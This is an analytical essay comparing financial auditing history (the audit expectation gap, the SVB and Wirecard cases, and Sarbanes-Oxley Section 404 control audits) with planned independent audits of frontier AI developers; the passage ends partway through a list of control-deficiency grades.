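# Whether the Audit Expectation Gap and the Early Years of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Predict How Audits of Frontier AI Developers Will Fare

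## What an audit is and what the comparison with finance claims

In an audit, an independent party systematically examines something and reports whether it meets given criteria. The best-known kind is the financial audit, in which an outside accounting firm examines a company's yearly accounts and reports whether they follow the accounting rules. Investors and lenders rely on that report because they cannot examine the books themselves.

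In 2026 American politicians and AI companies both turned to independent audits to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Illinois legislators ordered annual audits of the large developers from 2028. On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company will adopt "robust internal controls", engage an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies later agreed to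 hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls before the deadline for the standards.

All of this vocabulary comes from corporate accounting, and some advocates explicitly compare AI audits to financial ones. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, predicts that AI auditors "will act like financial accounting firms". If they do, the record of financial auditing should give some indication of what to expect. That record includes two well-documented problems. One is the expectation gap, the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what it believes they deliver. The other is the expensive and much-criticised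 start of Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required the auditors of larger US companies to report on internal controls as well as on accounts.

### The five parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants treat an audit as one kind of "assurance engagement", a job in which a practitioner gathers evidence to raise other people's confidence in some information. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants in many countries, lists five elements of such an engagement in its *2021 Handbook Volume 3*: three parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, evidence and a written report.

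Suppose a bakery asks a bank for a loan of $300,000. The owner draws up accounts that show a profit of $90,000 last year, and the bank wants someone other than the owner to check them. The audit has three parties. The owner is responsible for the accounts, the bank will use them, and the auditor checks them. The subject matter is how the bakery did last year and what it owns and owes, and the criteria are the accounting rules. For evidence, the auditor counts the stock, asks suppliers to confirm what the bakery owes them, recalculates some totals and traces a sample of sales to bank deposits. The auditor then issues a report with a conclusion on whether the accounts present the bakery's position fairly under those rules.

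The user can be part of the company. *The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, still counts the relationship as three-party when managers run the operations being examined and the company's own board reads the report. The White House accord could fit that description, since the readers it names are board committees.

Without a rule for spreading the cost of an oven, two honest auditors could endorse different profits for the bakery. A $50,000 oven reduces profit by $10,000 a year if the owner spreads the cost over five years, but by $5,000 a year over ten. The IAASB therefore requires criteria to be relevant to the users' decisions, complete, reliable (different practitioners should get reasonably consistent results from them), neutral and understandable. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. An auditor who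 does not expect the criteria to pass these tests should not accept the job as it stands. Promising less certainty does not solve the problem, because criteria that are unsuitable for a thorough audit are equally unsuitable for a lighter one. The auditor can instead narrow the job to an aspect for which good criteria exist, find or develop better criteria, or offer a different service, such as carrying out a list of agreed checks and reporting the facts without an overall conclusion.

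Audits also differ in who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, as defined in the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), someone other than the auditor, usually the company itself, measures the subject matter, and the auditor checks the result. The bakery's audit is of this kind. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the subject matter. Both count as assurance, and both appear in proposals for AI audits.

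### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and materiality

A full financial audit gives reasonable assurance, which the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), defines in *AS 1000* (2024) as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". Assurance can't be absolute because auditors test samples, much of their evidence is persuasive but not conclusive, and controls can fail without anyone noticing.

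The reasoning behind "high" starts from the fact that a serious error survives a financial audit only if it arises, the company's own checks miss it, and the auditor misses it too. Textbooks often multiply the probabilities of these three events. If there is a 50% chance that a serious error arises in the bakery's books, a 20% chance that the bakery's checks let it through and a 10% chance that the auditor then overlooks it, the chance that the accounts contain a serious error and still get a good report is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. The auditor controls only the last probability, and lowers it by doing more work. The IAASB warns that assessing these risks is a matter of judgment rather than precise measurement, so the arithmetic is best read as a description of how auditors think.

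Limited assurance rests on fewer procedures than reasonable assurance and leaves a larger risk of error. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, for example that a company "has complied, in all material respects" with a law. With limited assurance, the auditor reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that it has not. A lay reader might well take the two statements as equivalent. Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from barely meaningful confidence to just short of reasonable assurance. The IAASB adds that where a wrong conclusion would hurt users badly enough, reasonable assurance may be the only meaningful kind.

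The phrase "in all material respects" refers to materiality. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people using the information. A $40 shortage in the till will not change the bank's decision about the bakery, but an unrecorded debt of $60,000 probably will. Materiality depends on what users need to know, so it stays the same whether the assurance is reasonable or limited. The auditor therefore needs some idea of who the users are and what they are deciding.

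An auditor who finds no material departure from the criteria issues a clean opinion. Otherwise the auditor may qualify the opinion, issue an adverse one, or decline to conclude. A company that withholds necessary evidence is not entitled to a clean opinion at either level of assurance.

### Opinions on results and opinions on controls

Internal control means the procedures a company uses to make sure that its reports are right and its rules are followed. At the bakery, one employee might take the cash while another compares the till record with the bank deposits. The part that concerns accounts is called internal control over financial reporting. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes it as the controls designed to provide reasonable assurance that financial statements are reliable and follow US accounting rules. Internal controls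 also cover matters outside accounting, such as who may enter the kitchen or who may copy an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

An auditor can give an opinion on the accounts, on the controls that produced them, or on both. The model report in the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the standard for audits under Section 404, has a separate sentence for each, and the two opinions can differ. Suppose one employee at the bakery both takes the cash and keeps the books, and happens to be honest. The accounts are correct, yet nothing would have stopped a theft. Auditors call such a flaw a material weakness if it is serious enough that a material misstatement might well get past the controls, and the PCAOB notes that one may exist even when the accounts contain no material error. Sound controls do not guarantee correct accounts either. The model report includes a warning that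 controls may fail to prevent or detect misstatements and may become inadequate as conditions change.

In the United States, PCAOB rules don't allow an auditor to audit a company's controls over financial reporting without also auditing the financial statements produced under those controls. Under the White House accord, as Rugaber and colleagues describe it, the external auditor assesses whether the controls are working.

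### Evaluation, verification and audit applied to AI

People who work on AI safety use "audit" loosely. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, found the word applied to journalists' investigations, tests by a company's own staff and examinations by outsiders with full access. They would reserve the term for an independent examination against public criteria that ends in a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, whereas a risk assessment typically produces an open-ended list of concerns.

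*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from verification and evaluation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. The paper defines evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or characterises AI systems or the organisations behind them. Developers commonly use the word more narrowly, to mean a test of what a system can do or tends to do, and that sense is more useful here. An audit may draw on both verification and evaluation, but it adds a qualified examiner, a systematic process and a conclusion that others can rely on.

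Suppose a developer's published safety framework bars the sale of any model until it has passed a test of whether it gives help with biological weapons. Running the test is an evaluation. Checking the logs to confirm that the developer ran it before release is verification. In an audit, the auditor would judge whether the developer followed its framework over the year, and perhaps also whether the framework meets some outside standard, and would sign a conclusion. A model could pass the test and the developer could still fail the audit because staff had skipped the test for three other models.

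Lam and colleagues also distinguish measuring from checking. In what they call direct assessment, the auditor tests the AI system, while in indirect verification the company tests it and the auditor examines the company's evidence. They base their own procedure on indirect verification, partly because auditors who run the tests may not judge their own work impartially, but they concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping.

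Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI, loosely comparable to limited and reasonable assurance in finance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them at the lowest level and could rule out material deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. They count a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among the first examples of the lowest level. The review covered a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models.

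### The prediction

With these terms in place, the pessimistic forecast for AI audits runs as follows.

1. Audits of frontier AI developers share the structure of financial audits: an outside examiner gathers evidence about a company and issues a conclusion for people who cannot check for themselves.
2. In finance, that structure produced a lasting expectation gap and, when Congress extended it to internal controls, a first phase of compliance theatre, meaning activity that produces evidence of compliance without lowering the risk the rule was meant to lower.
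3. AI audits lack what later eased those troubles in finance, such as settled standards and a public body that inspects the auditors.
4. Therefore AI audits will fare as badly as financial audits did, or worse.

Parts of this argument are already common. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing, but they list the expectation gap and the drift into box-ticking among the mistakes in finance that AI auditing should be designed to avoid. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion piece about the White House accord, Desai (2026) addresses the third premise by asking who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial stake in the answer.

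The argument depends heavily on the word "produced" in the second premise. If the three-party structure itself causes the troubles, anything with that structure should have them too. If they came from something incidental, such as a rushed deadline or a badly drafted standard, sharing the structure gives little reason to expect them again. The two troubles may also have different causes, so the forecast could be right about one and wrong about the other.

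There are two alternatives to the pessimistic conclusion. One accepts the first two premises but treats the third as temporary, expecting AI audits to repeat the history and then improve as inspectors and standards arrive. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB to speed up that improvement. The other alternative is that the cases differ too much for the record to support a forecast in either direction. One such difference may be speed, since Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Someone who rejects the comparison can still expect AI audits to fail or succeed, but needs reasons from outside finance.

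### What would count as faring well or badly

"Badly" needs a measure, and there are at least four.

The most obvious measure of how AI audits fare is whether they find risks that the developer had missed or hidden. In finance, a restatement, which is a company's correction of accounts it has already published, shows that an earlier audit missed something. For AI, there is some evidence that outside testing short of an audit can find such risks. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by government institutes in Britain and the United States that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release. Missed risks are harder to count. A serious incident at a developer with a clean opinion would suggest that the audit missed something, but if serious incidents are rare, a year without one is weak evidence that the audits worked.

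A second measure is whether developers behave differently, such as by fixing a fault after an audit or by investing in safeguards earlier because they expect one. Writing a new policy that nobody follows does not count as a change in behavior.

An audit also has to leave investors, officials and the public with a correct understanding of what the auditor certified. An accurate report can fail to do this, for example if readers take a clean opinion on a company's procedures as a finding that its models are safe.

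The last consideration is cost, which includes fees, staff time, delay, and the safety work that the same people would otherwise have done. Brundage and colleagues expect costs to rise with the level of assurance. They also note that if only some developers take part, those who pay for audits may fall behind competitors who do not. High costs do not in themselves make an audit a failure if it finds enough.

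The prediction involves two problems, an expectation gap and compliance theatre, which show up on different measures. An expectation gap means that audits fail to inform readers, and it can persist even when the audits catch real faults at a reasonable price. In compliance theatre, audits fail to find risks or change conduct, usually at considerable cost, and this can happen even when every reader understands what the auditor signed.

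## The expectation gap in financial auditing

Carl Liggio, the general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young, introduced the phrase "expectation gap" into the auditing literature in 1974. According to *The Impact of Undergraduate Auditing Modules on the Audit Expectations Gap* (Pierce and Kilcommins, 1997), he meant the difference between the performance that accountants expected and the performance that users of accounts expected. In the same year, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants appointed an independent commission under Manuel Cohen, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to find out whether such a gap existed.

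The Cohen Commission, formally the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, concluded in its *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1978) that an expectation gap existed. Users of accounts wanted auditors to examine a company's affairs in depth, monitor its managers and concern themselves with fraud and illegal conduct, and believed auditors were doing less than this. The commission thought these expectations were generally reasonable, although many users misunderstood what an auditor does. It held that auditors and the companies that prepare accounts were mainly responsible for narrowing the gap. It thought the profession's failure to keep pace with changes in American business mattered more than any particular piece of bad work.

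Many accountants preferred to attribute the gap to public ignorance. The two explanations call for different remedies, and for some years nobody had a good way to work out how much of the gap each accounted for.

### Porter's three parts

Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher in New Zealand, pointed out that the early definitions did not account for auditors who do their job badly. If users and auditors agree on what the job is and the auditor then skips half of it, Liggio's gap is zero. In a 1993 article, Porter instead measured the gap between what society expects of auditors and how it thinks they perform. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020), a review of 88 articles, describes the three parts into which Porter divided this gap. They are listed below, with the bakery as an example.

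- Unreasonable expectations are demands that go beyond what auditors can reasonably accomplish. The bank might expect the auditor to guarantee that the bakery will still be in business in five years.
- Deficient standards are duties that it would be reasonable to ask of auditors but that law and professional standards do not yet impose. The bank might want to hear about weak cash controls that the auditor noticed, when no rule requires the auditor to mention them.
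- Deficient performance is the shortfall between the duties auditors already have and how well people think they carry them out. The auditor might have signed the report without counting the stock.

The line between the first two parts depends on which duties count as reasonable. Porter considered a duty reasonable if its benefits exceeded its costs, but people can disagree about whether they do. An auditor who has to pay damages for missing a fraud may well estimate a higher cost for a new duty than an investor would.

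Porter tested the scheme in 1989 with a survey in New Zealand about 30 possible duties of auditors. Respondents included auditors, company officers, financial analysts, lawyers, journalists and members of the general public. Deficient standards accounted for 50% of the gap, unreasonable expectations for 34% and deficient performance for 16%. Because the public's unreasonable expectations explained only about a third of the gap, the results fit the Cohen Commission's view better than the profession's.

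The percentages depend on which duties the questionnaire lists, since adding more far-fetched ones would probably produce a larger share of unreasonable expectations. They also measure unmet expectations rather than losses, so a duty that auditors perform badly once a decade, at a cost of billions, can make up very little of the gap. The last part of the gap is based on perceptions of work that most respondents had never seen. A 2017 survey in Libya, which Quick lists, found almost the same split (49%, 36% and 15%). This is some evidence that the New Zealand result was not a fluke, though a shared method could also produce similar numbers.

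Porter later repeated the study in New Zealand and the United Kingdom with Ciarán Ó hÓgartaigh and Rachel Baskerville, publishing the results in 2012. The list had grown to 55 actual and potential responsibilities. For each, respondents said whether it was an existing duty, how well auditors performed it if so, and whether it ought to be a duty. Quick reports that deficient standards and unreasonable expectations were again the largest parts of the gap in both countries, but that the whole gap was nearly 40% wider in New Zealand than in the United Kingdom.

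The changes over time are more useful for forecasting. In the UK, the parts of the gap due to unreasonable expectations and deficient performance had both shrunk since a 1999 survey, while in New Zealand both had grown. Porter and colleagues attributed the UK's improvement to wide public discussion of auditing and stricter monitoring of auditors. Two countries are too few to establish the cause. But both have the same three-party arrangement of outside auditors, companies and readers, and the gap moved in opposite directions, so the arrangement alone can't determine the size of the gap. The part due to deficient standards narrowed in both countries because standard-setters had turned some reasonable expectations into duties.

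The researchers' list of unreasonable expectations includes guaranteeing that the company is financially sound, detecting minor thefts, and reporting on the company's non-financial controls and its procedures for identifying operational risks. Frontier AI developers have agreed to hire auditors for something close to that reporting, so a task that is unreasonable to expect of a financial auditor may be the whole job of another kind of auditor.

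### What the general public believes

Many of Porter's respondents worked with accounts. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) put simpler questions to 1,000 members of the public in each of 11 countries for its report *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019).

Only 34% of respondents picked the correct description of an auditor's role, which is to give an opinion on whether the accounts are true and fair and free of material mistakes. Guessing at random among the four descriptions would have scored 25%, the same as the British respondents. The test was a little harsh, because one of the wrong answers was that an auditor "verifies" that the accounts have no material mistakes. Someone could miss the difference between verifying and giving an opinion and still have a fair idea of what auditors do.

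The answers about company failure are harder to explain away. When ACCA asked whether companies would stop failing if auditors did their job properly, 55% of respondents said yes, rising to 75% in Malaysia. But a company with accurate accounts can still fail because it loses its customers. Asked whether audit should evolve to prevent company failures, 70% said yes. On fraud, 35% expected auditors to detect and report every case, however small. Respondents were less enthusiastic about paying. A small increase in fees was the most popular answer in most countries, but only 34% chose it, and in four countries the most popular answer on timing was that audits should take less time.

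Among respondents who identified the auditor's role correctly, 46% were content with the existing duty on fraud, compared with 18% of those who thought that auditors verify the accuracy of accounts. This is a correlation, and people who work in business may both know more about audits and sympathise more with auditors. Ignorance may explain part of the demand for auditors to do more, but not all of it, since fewer than half of the better-informed group chose the existing duty.

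ACCA divides the gap differently from Porter. Its "knowledge gap" is the difference between what the public thinks auditors do and what they actually do, its "performance gap" is auditors' failure to follow existing standards, and its "evolution gap" is whatever the public wants beyond those standards. ACCA has no separate category for unreasonable demands. It therefore does not have to decide which demands are unreasonable, but it puts the wish that auditors prevent bankruptcies in the same category as a modest wish for more work on a company's cash position.

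### Why the gap lasts

People have known about the gap for half a century, and Quick concludes that the many regulatory efforts to narrow it have only partly succeeded.

One reason is that readers judge an audit by what happens afterwards, while the auditor certifies only that the accounts met certain rules after a limited amount of checking. Suppose every audit leaves a 1% chance of an undetected serious error, as the bakery's did. Across 4,000 companies, about 40 sets of accounts a year would contain a serious error and still receive a clean opinion. The public will hear about those 40, even if all 4,000 auditors followed the standards. It will also hear about companies that collapsed with accurate accounts, and may blame their auditors too.

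Many users also want more certainty than any audit can give. In Epstein and Geiger's 1994 survey of American investors, summarised by Quick, 47% wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material errors, and 71% wanted the same assurance about fraud. Ruhnke and Schmidt, who surveyed auditors and users in Germany in 2014, found that even the auditors were not completely familiar with the concept of reasonable assurance.

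ACCA suggests that expectations can also grow in line with what auditors can do, so that each new duty makes the next seem natural. It observes that the gap returns whenever a large company fails. American legislators passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after scandals at WorldCom and at Enron, a client of Arthur Andersen. The collapse of the construction company Carillion set off another round of reviews in Britain.

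The role of auditors has changed along with public expectations. Finding fraud was once the main purpose of an audit, so members of the public who still see it that way hold a view that auditors used to share. In 1896 an English appeal judge, Lord Justice Lopes, described the auditor as a watchdog and not a bloodhound. The profession moved away from detecting fraud over time, and regulators later restored parts of the duty after successive scandals.

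### Whether anyone could eliminate it

In "The Impossibility of Eliminating the Expectations Gap" (1998), Prem Sikka, Anthony Puxty, Hugh Willmott and Christine Cooper argued that some group's idea of an audit will always differ from the official one, because the word "audit" has no fixed meaning on which everyone could finally agree. Auditors want a definition that limits what they can be sued for, while investors, employees and creditors want one that protects them. The definition that prevails at a given time reflects the balance between these groups, and any of them can reopen the question when circumstances change.

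The same four writers had argued in 1992 that educating the public was the profession's way of narrowing the gap on its own terms. Pierce and Kilcommins accept that this argument has some force, but respond that some expectations are unreasonable and that education can reduce them. Ojo (2006), in *Eliminating the Audit Expectations Gap*, replies more directly to the impossibility argument. She argues that particular elements of an audit, above all the duty to detect fraud and error, can be defined relatively objectively, even though the definition of an audit as a whole may be open to challenge.

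Ojo seems right that lawmakers can write down what an auditor must do about fraud and that courts can apply it. But people can still want a different rule, so this doesn't refute the central claim of Sikka and colleagues that the gap cannot be eliminated. Their claim is weaker than it sounds, because such a gap can still be large or small, and Porter's British figures suggest that it can shrink. For a new kind of audit, the claim is a reason to expect some gap, but it doesn't help predict how much damage the gap will do.

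Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, raised a more troubling possibility in *The Audit Society* (1997), which is that audits reliably produce only comfort, the feeling that someone has checked. The book describes the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to universities, hospitals and local government. Outsiders can rarely observe how good an audit was, because they see only a short report and perhaps, years later, a scandal. Auditors increasingly check an organisation's control systems rather than its actual work, and the organisation rearranges itself to produce records that auditors can check. Auditing survives its failures because people blame the particular auditor and demand more auditing.

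If Power is right, the gap is more serious than readers overestimating a useful product, because the overestimate is much of what they are paying for. Still, the comfort an audit gives can be justified, as when a bank lends at a lower rate because an auditor counted the stock. The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities also noted that managers and employees may behave better because they know an audit is coming, a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone reading the report. Power's thesis is best read as a warning that demand for audits is poor evidence that they work.

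### Longer reports and better-informed readers

*The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (Gold, Gronewold and Pott, 2012) tested whether explaining an auditor's job in the audit report reduces misunderstanding of it. German auditors and users of accounts read a summary of a firm's financial statements together with an audit report. Some received only the auditor's opinion. Others received the longer version introduced by ISA 700, the international standard on audit reports, which also explained the responsibilities of managers and auditors and what an audit involves. Auditors and users broadly agreed about the managers' responsibilities and the reliability of the statements. They disagreed about the auditor's responsibilities, and the explanations did not reduce the disagreement.

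A better-worded report probably has even less effect outside the laboratory. The participants in that experiment were given the report, but the UK's competition regulator, which ACCA quotes, observed in 2018 that "most people will never read an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts".

Other studies are more favourable to longer reports, but they also show a side effect. Quick describes a 1991 British experiment in which an expanded report changed business students' views on the matters it covered but also raised their expectations about matters it did not cover. An Australian study from 1994 found that new wording removed some differences between auditors and users and created others. This may be because a longer report looks like the product of a more thorough audit.

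Standard-setters have since tried more specific disclosures. Auditors of listed companies in many countries now describe "key audit matters", the issues that needed most of their attention, such as the value of a doubtful loan. *The effect of disclosing key audit matters and accounting standard precision* (Coram and Wang, 2020) reports an experiment with nonprofessional users in which the disclosure did not by itself affect the gap. But in a 2019 experiment by Kachelmeier and colleagues, cited by Quick, readers who saw a key audit matter thought the audit gave less assurance, which brought them closer to the auditors' own view. Specific warnings may therefore work better than general explanations, but the evidence is limited and mixed.

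Teaching works better, at least on students. Pierce and Kilcommins gave a questionnaire to business and accounting students in Dublin at the start and end of an academic year, with 428 and 390 responses. The students rated correct and incorrect statements about audit rules on a five-point scale, and the researchers measured misunderstanding by how far each answer fell short of the best one. Misunderstanding fell significantly only among students who had taken a module or course in auditing. A study in Bangladesh also found that education narrowed the gap, although lessons about accounting scandals created some unreasonable expectations. But as Quick concedes, it is impossible to teach auditing to millions of shareholders and voters.

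### Wider duties on fraud and going concern

The alternative is to change what auditors do. This addresses deficient standards, the largest part of the gap in Porter's 1989 survey. The later surveys suggest that it can work.

The IAASB has revised its standards in the two areas where the public most often wants more. One of these standards, ISA 240, covers fraud. It already required auditors to obtain reasonable assurance that accounts are free of material misstatement from fraud or error, while stating that they are more likely to miss fraud because the people responsible try to hide it. The revised version requires auditors to look for signs of fraud more deliberately throughout their work. For publicly traded companies, auditors must also tell readers about key audit matters related to fraud.

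ISA 570 covers "going concern", the assumption that a company will stay in business for the near future. The revised version requires managers to assess that assumption for at least twelve months from the date they approve the accounts, rather than from the end of the financial year, which is usually some months earlier. It also requires every audit report to include a section on going concern, even when the auditor found no problem.

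Both revisions apply to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so nobody can measure their effect yet. They will probably move some demands out of the deficient-standards category, as earlier revisions did. In the new section on going concern, an auditor who reports finding no material uncertainty is describing the result of some procedures, but readers may take the statement as a promise that the company will survive. This misreading seems likely, since 55% of ACCA's respondents already believed that proper auditing would prevent company failures. Wider duties also give auditors more ways to fall short, so deficient performance could grow even as standards improve.

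### The clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank

On 24 February 2023 the accounting firm KPMG signed a clean opinion on the 2022 accounts of SVB Financial Group, the parent of Silicon Valley Bank. Regulators closed the bank fourteen days later.

The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost market value as interest rates rose. American accounting rules let a company carry bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it intends and is able to hold them until they mature. SVB's annual report showed about $91 billion of bonds carried this way, and the notes to the accounts disclosed that their market value was about $15 billion lower. Shareholders' equity, which absorbs losses, was about $16 billion. The loss would disappear if the bank could wait for the bonds to mature, but it would use up nearly all of the equity if the bank had to sell them early. On 8 March SVB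 announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion.

To many people a clean opinion followed by a collapse within two weeks looked like an obvious audit failure. Porter's scheme separates three complaints.

Anyone who took KPMG's opinion to mean that the bank was safe had an unreasonable expectation. The opinion was on whether the accounts followed the rules, and a bank can follow them and still lose its depositors in a day. Porter and colleagues list a guarantee of financial soundness among unreasonable expectations for this reason.

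A more careful critic might say that KPMG should have drawn attention to the $15 billion, given how much of the bank's funding could be withdrawn at short notice. No rule required an auditor to comment in general terms on a bank's exposure to a run, so this complaint falls under deficient standards if such a duty would be worth having. The argument for the duty is that the number appeared in the notes, which few depositors read. But an auditor's public warning about a bank could start the run it describes, which makes banks a harder case than most companies.

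The last complaint is that KPMG fell short of the duties it had. US standards require an auditor to consider whether there is substantial doubt that a company can continue operating for up to a year after the date of its accounts. KPMG also had to examine whether SVB could hold its bonds to maturity, given that deposits had fallen from about $189 billion to $173 billion during 2022. KPMG defended its work. Whether the complaint is justified depends on what the firm knew, or should have found out, by 24 February. The speed of the collapse does not settle the question, because a run that a competent auditor would have worried about can look as sudden as one that nobody foresaw.

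The first two complaints are enough to explain most of the public's surprise. Showing that KPMG's performance was deficient would require evidence from its working papers.

### Wirecard and the gap as an excuse

Auditors have an interest in blaming every scandal on the public's misunderstanding of audits, but people who misunderstand audits can still have a legitimate complaint. ACCA, which represents accountants, admits that some in the profession may have used the public's lack of understanding as a reason to resist change, and it rejects that reasoning.

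Wirecard, a German payments company, is the clearest recent example. It collapsed in June 2020 after €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts turned out not to exist. The accounting firm EY had given it clean opinions for about a decade. When the fraud came out, EY described it as an elaborate scheme by several parties to deceive investors and the auditor. EY also said that even extensive procedures may not uncover that kind of collusion, which is true in general.

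But checking that a company's money is in the bank is one of an auditor's most basic tasks, and auditors normally do it by asking the bank directly. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY did not get confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums for Wirecard, and relied instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. In 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies in Germany.

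It is reasonable to expect an auditor to establish whether €1.9 billion exists, so Wirecard belongs mainly under deficient performance, the smallest part of the gap in Porter's survey. The case shows that a small share of unmet expectations can matter a great deal.

EY's defence would have been fair if it had made the proper checks and the forgers had still deceived it. Investors could not have told from the clean opinions whether EY had made those checks, but APAS could, because it had the power to examine what EY had done.

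## Section 404 and its first years

The complaints about Wirecard and Silicon Valley Bank concerned auditors' opinions on accounts. After Enron and WorldCom, Congress decided that investors also needed an opinion on the controls used to produce the accounts, and required one in Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Section 404(a) requires a company's managers to state in the annual report that they are responsible for internal control over financial reporting, and to assess whether it was effective at the end of the financial year. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to attest to that assessment as part of the engagement to audit the accounts.

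Congress left the details to two regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote the rules for managers in 2003. The PCAOB, which the same Act created, adopted the standard for auditors on 9 March 2004. Larger companies had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004, so auditors had the finished standard for only about eight months before the first year-ends.

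### Criteria ten years older than the law

Auditors and managers could use existing criteria for evaluating internal control. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003) traces them to the Treadway Commission, a private body that five accounting and finance associations sponsored in 1985 to study fraudulent financial reporting. In 1987 the commission recommended that its sponsors agree on a common definition of internal control, because several were in use. The sponsors' joint committee, usually called COSO, published *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* in 1992.

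COSO divided internal control into five components. The control environment is the attitude and organisation at the top of a company. Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, and control activities are the specific checks, such as a second signature on large payments. Information and communication means getting the right facts to the right people, and monitoring means checking that the other four components still work. The framework covers a company's operations and legal compliance as well as its financial reports.

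The SEC first proposed a definition of internal control from an auditing standard. Several commenters objected that this standard helped auditors to plan their work but gave managers no measure of whether controls were effective, and a committee of the American Bar Association doubted that the rule could work without such a measure. The final rule required managers to use a recognised framework. The PCAOB's standard, which the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004) reproduces, accepted the COSO framework as suitable. To qualify, a framework had to come from a body of experts who had consulted the public and pass much the same tests as the IAASB sets for criteria.

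The SEC adopted only the part of COSO that deals with financial reporting. Some respondents wanted the rule to cover risk management and corporate governance as well. The SEC declined, partly because of the cost and partly because accountants had not traditionally tested or vouched for controls outside financial reporting.

The COSO framework describes what a sound system of internal control contains, but not how many transactions an auditor should check or how bad a failure must be before investors are told about it. The PCAOB had to answer those questions in Auditing Standard No. 2.

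### One control through a first-year audit

In a variation on an example from the appendices to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, a company makes industrial pumps. Under its standard contract, the customer owns a pump as soon as it leaves the factory, so the company records the revenue that day. Salespeople sometimes agree to shipping terms under which the customer owns the pump only on delivery. If such a pump leaves on 29 December and arrives on 4 January, the revenue belongs in the next year. To prevent mistakes, an accountant reads every altered contract and approves the date of the revenue entry.

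The managers first document how a sale begins, who authorises it, how it reaches the ledger, where an error or a fraud could enter, and which control should catch it. They must also test the contract review themselves, because they may not use the auditor's tests to support their own assessment. Failing to document the control's design adequately is itself a deficiency, even if the accountant performs the review perfectly.

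The auditor then decides which controls to test. Revenue is a significant account if there is more than a remote chance that it contains a material error, and the auditor must judge this without taking the company's controls into account. For each significant account, the auditor considers how it could be wrong. For example, a sale might be fictitious, have the wrong amount, or be recorded in the wrong year. The auditor needs evidence every year about the controls over each of these risks. The contract review guards against recording revenue in the wrong year, so the auditor tests it. The auditor can leave out a second control that does the same job.

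The auditor then does a walkthrough, following one real sale from the order to the accounts with the same documents and computer systems the staff use. Along the way, the auditor asks the accountant what errors have turned up and whether anyone has asked for an exception to the procedure. An accountant who has never found an error may work with very careful salespeople, or may not know what to look for.

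The walkthrough shows how the control is supposed to work. To find out whether it worked all year, the auditor tests a sample. Suppose the salespeople altered 400 contracts and the accountant's initials appear on all of them. Initials don't prove that anyone read the contract, so the auditor picks 25 contracts and repeats the review, working out from the shipping terms when the company should have recorded each sale. The sample size comes from an example in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2* about payments to suppliers. In that example, the auditor would respond to one failure by looking for the cause and testing more items, and a second failure would mean that the control was not effective.

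A sample of 25 is more likely to reveal a control that fails often than one that fails occasionally. If the accountant gets 10% of the altered contracts wrong, the chance that 25 of them chosen at random are all correct is 0.9 to the power of 25, or about 7%. If the accountant gets 5% wrong, the chance is about 28%.

Suppose the auditor finds that the accountant has been checking prices and quantities but has never checked the shipping terms. The auditor must assign this failure one of the standard's three grades, based on how likely it is to cause a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be, even if none has occurred.

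- A deficiency is any flaw in the design or operation of a control that keeps staff from preventing or catching misstatements in time.
- A significant deficiency creates more than a remote likelihood that a misstatement will get through that is more than inconsequential.
- A material weakness creates more than a remote likelihood that a material misstatement will get through.

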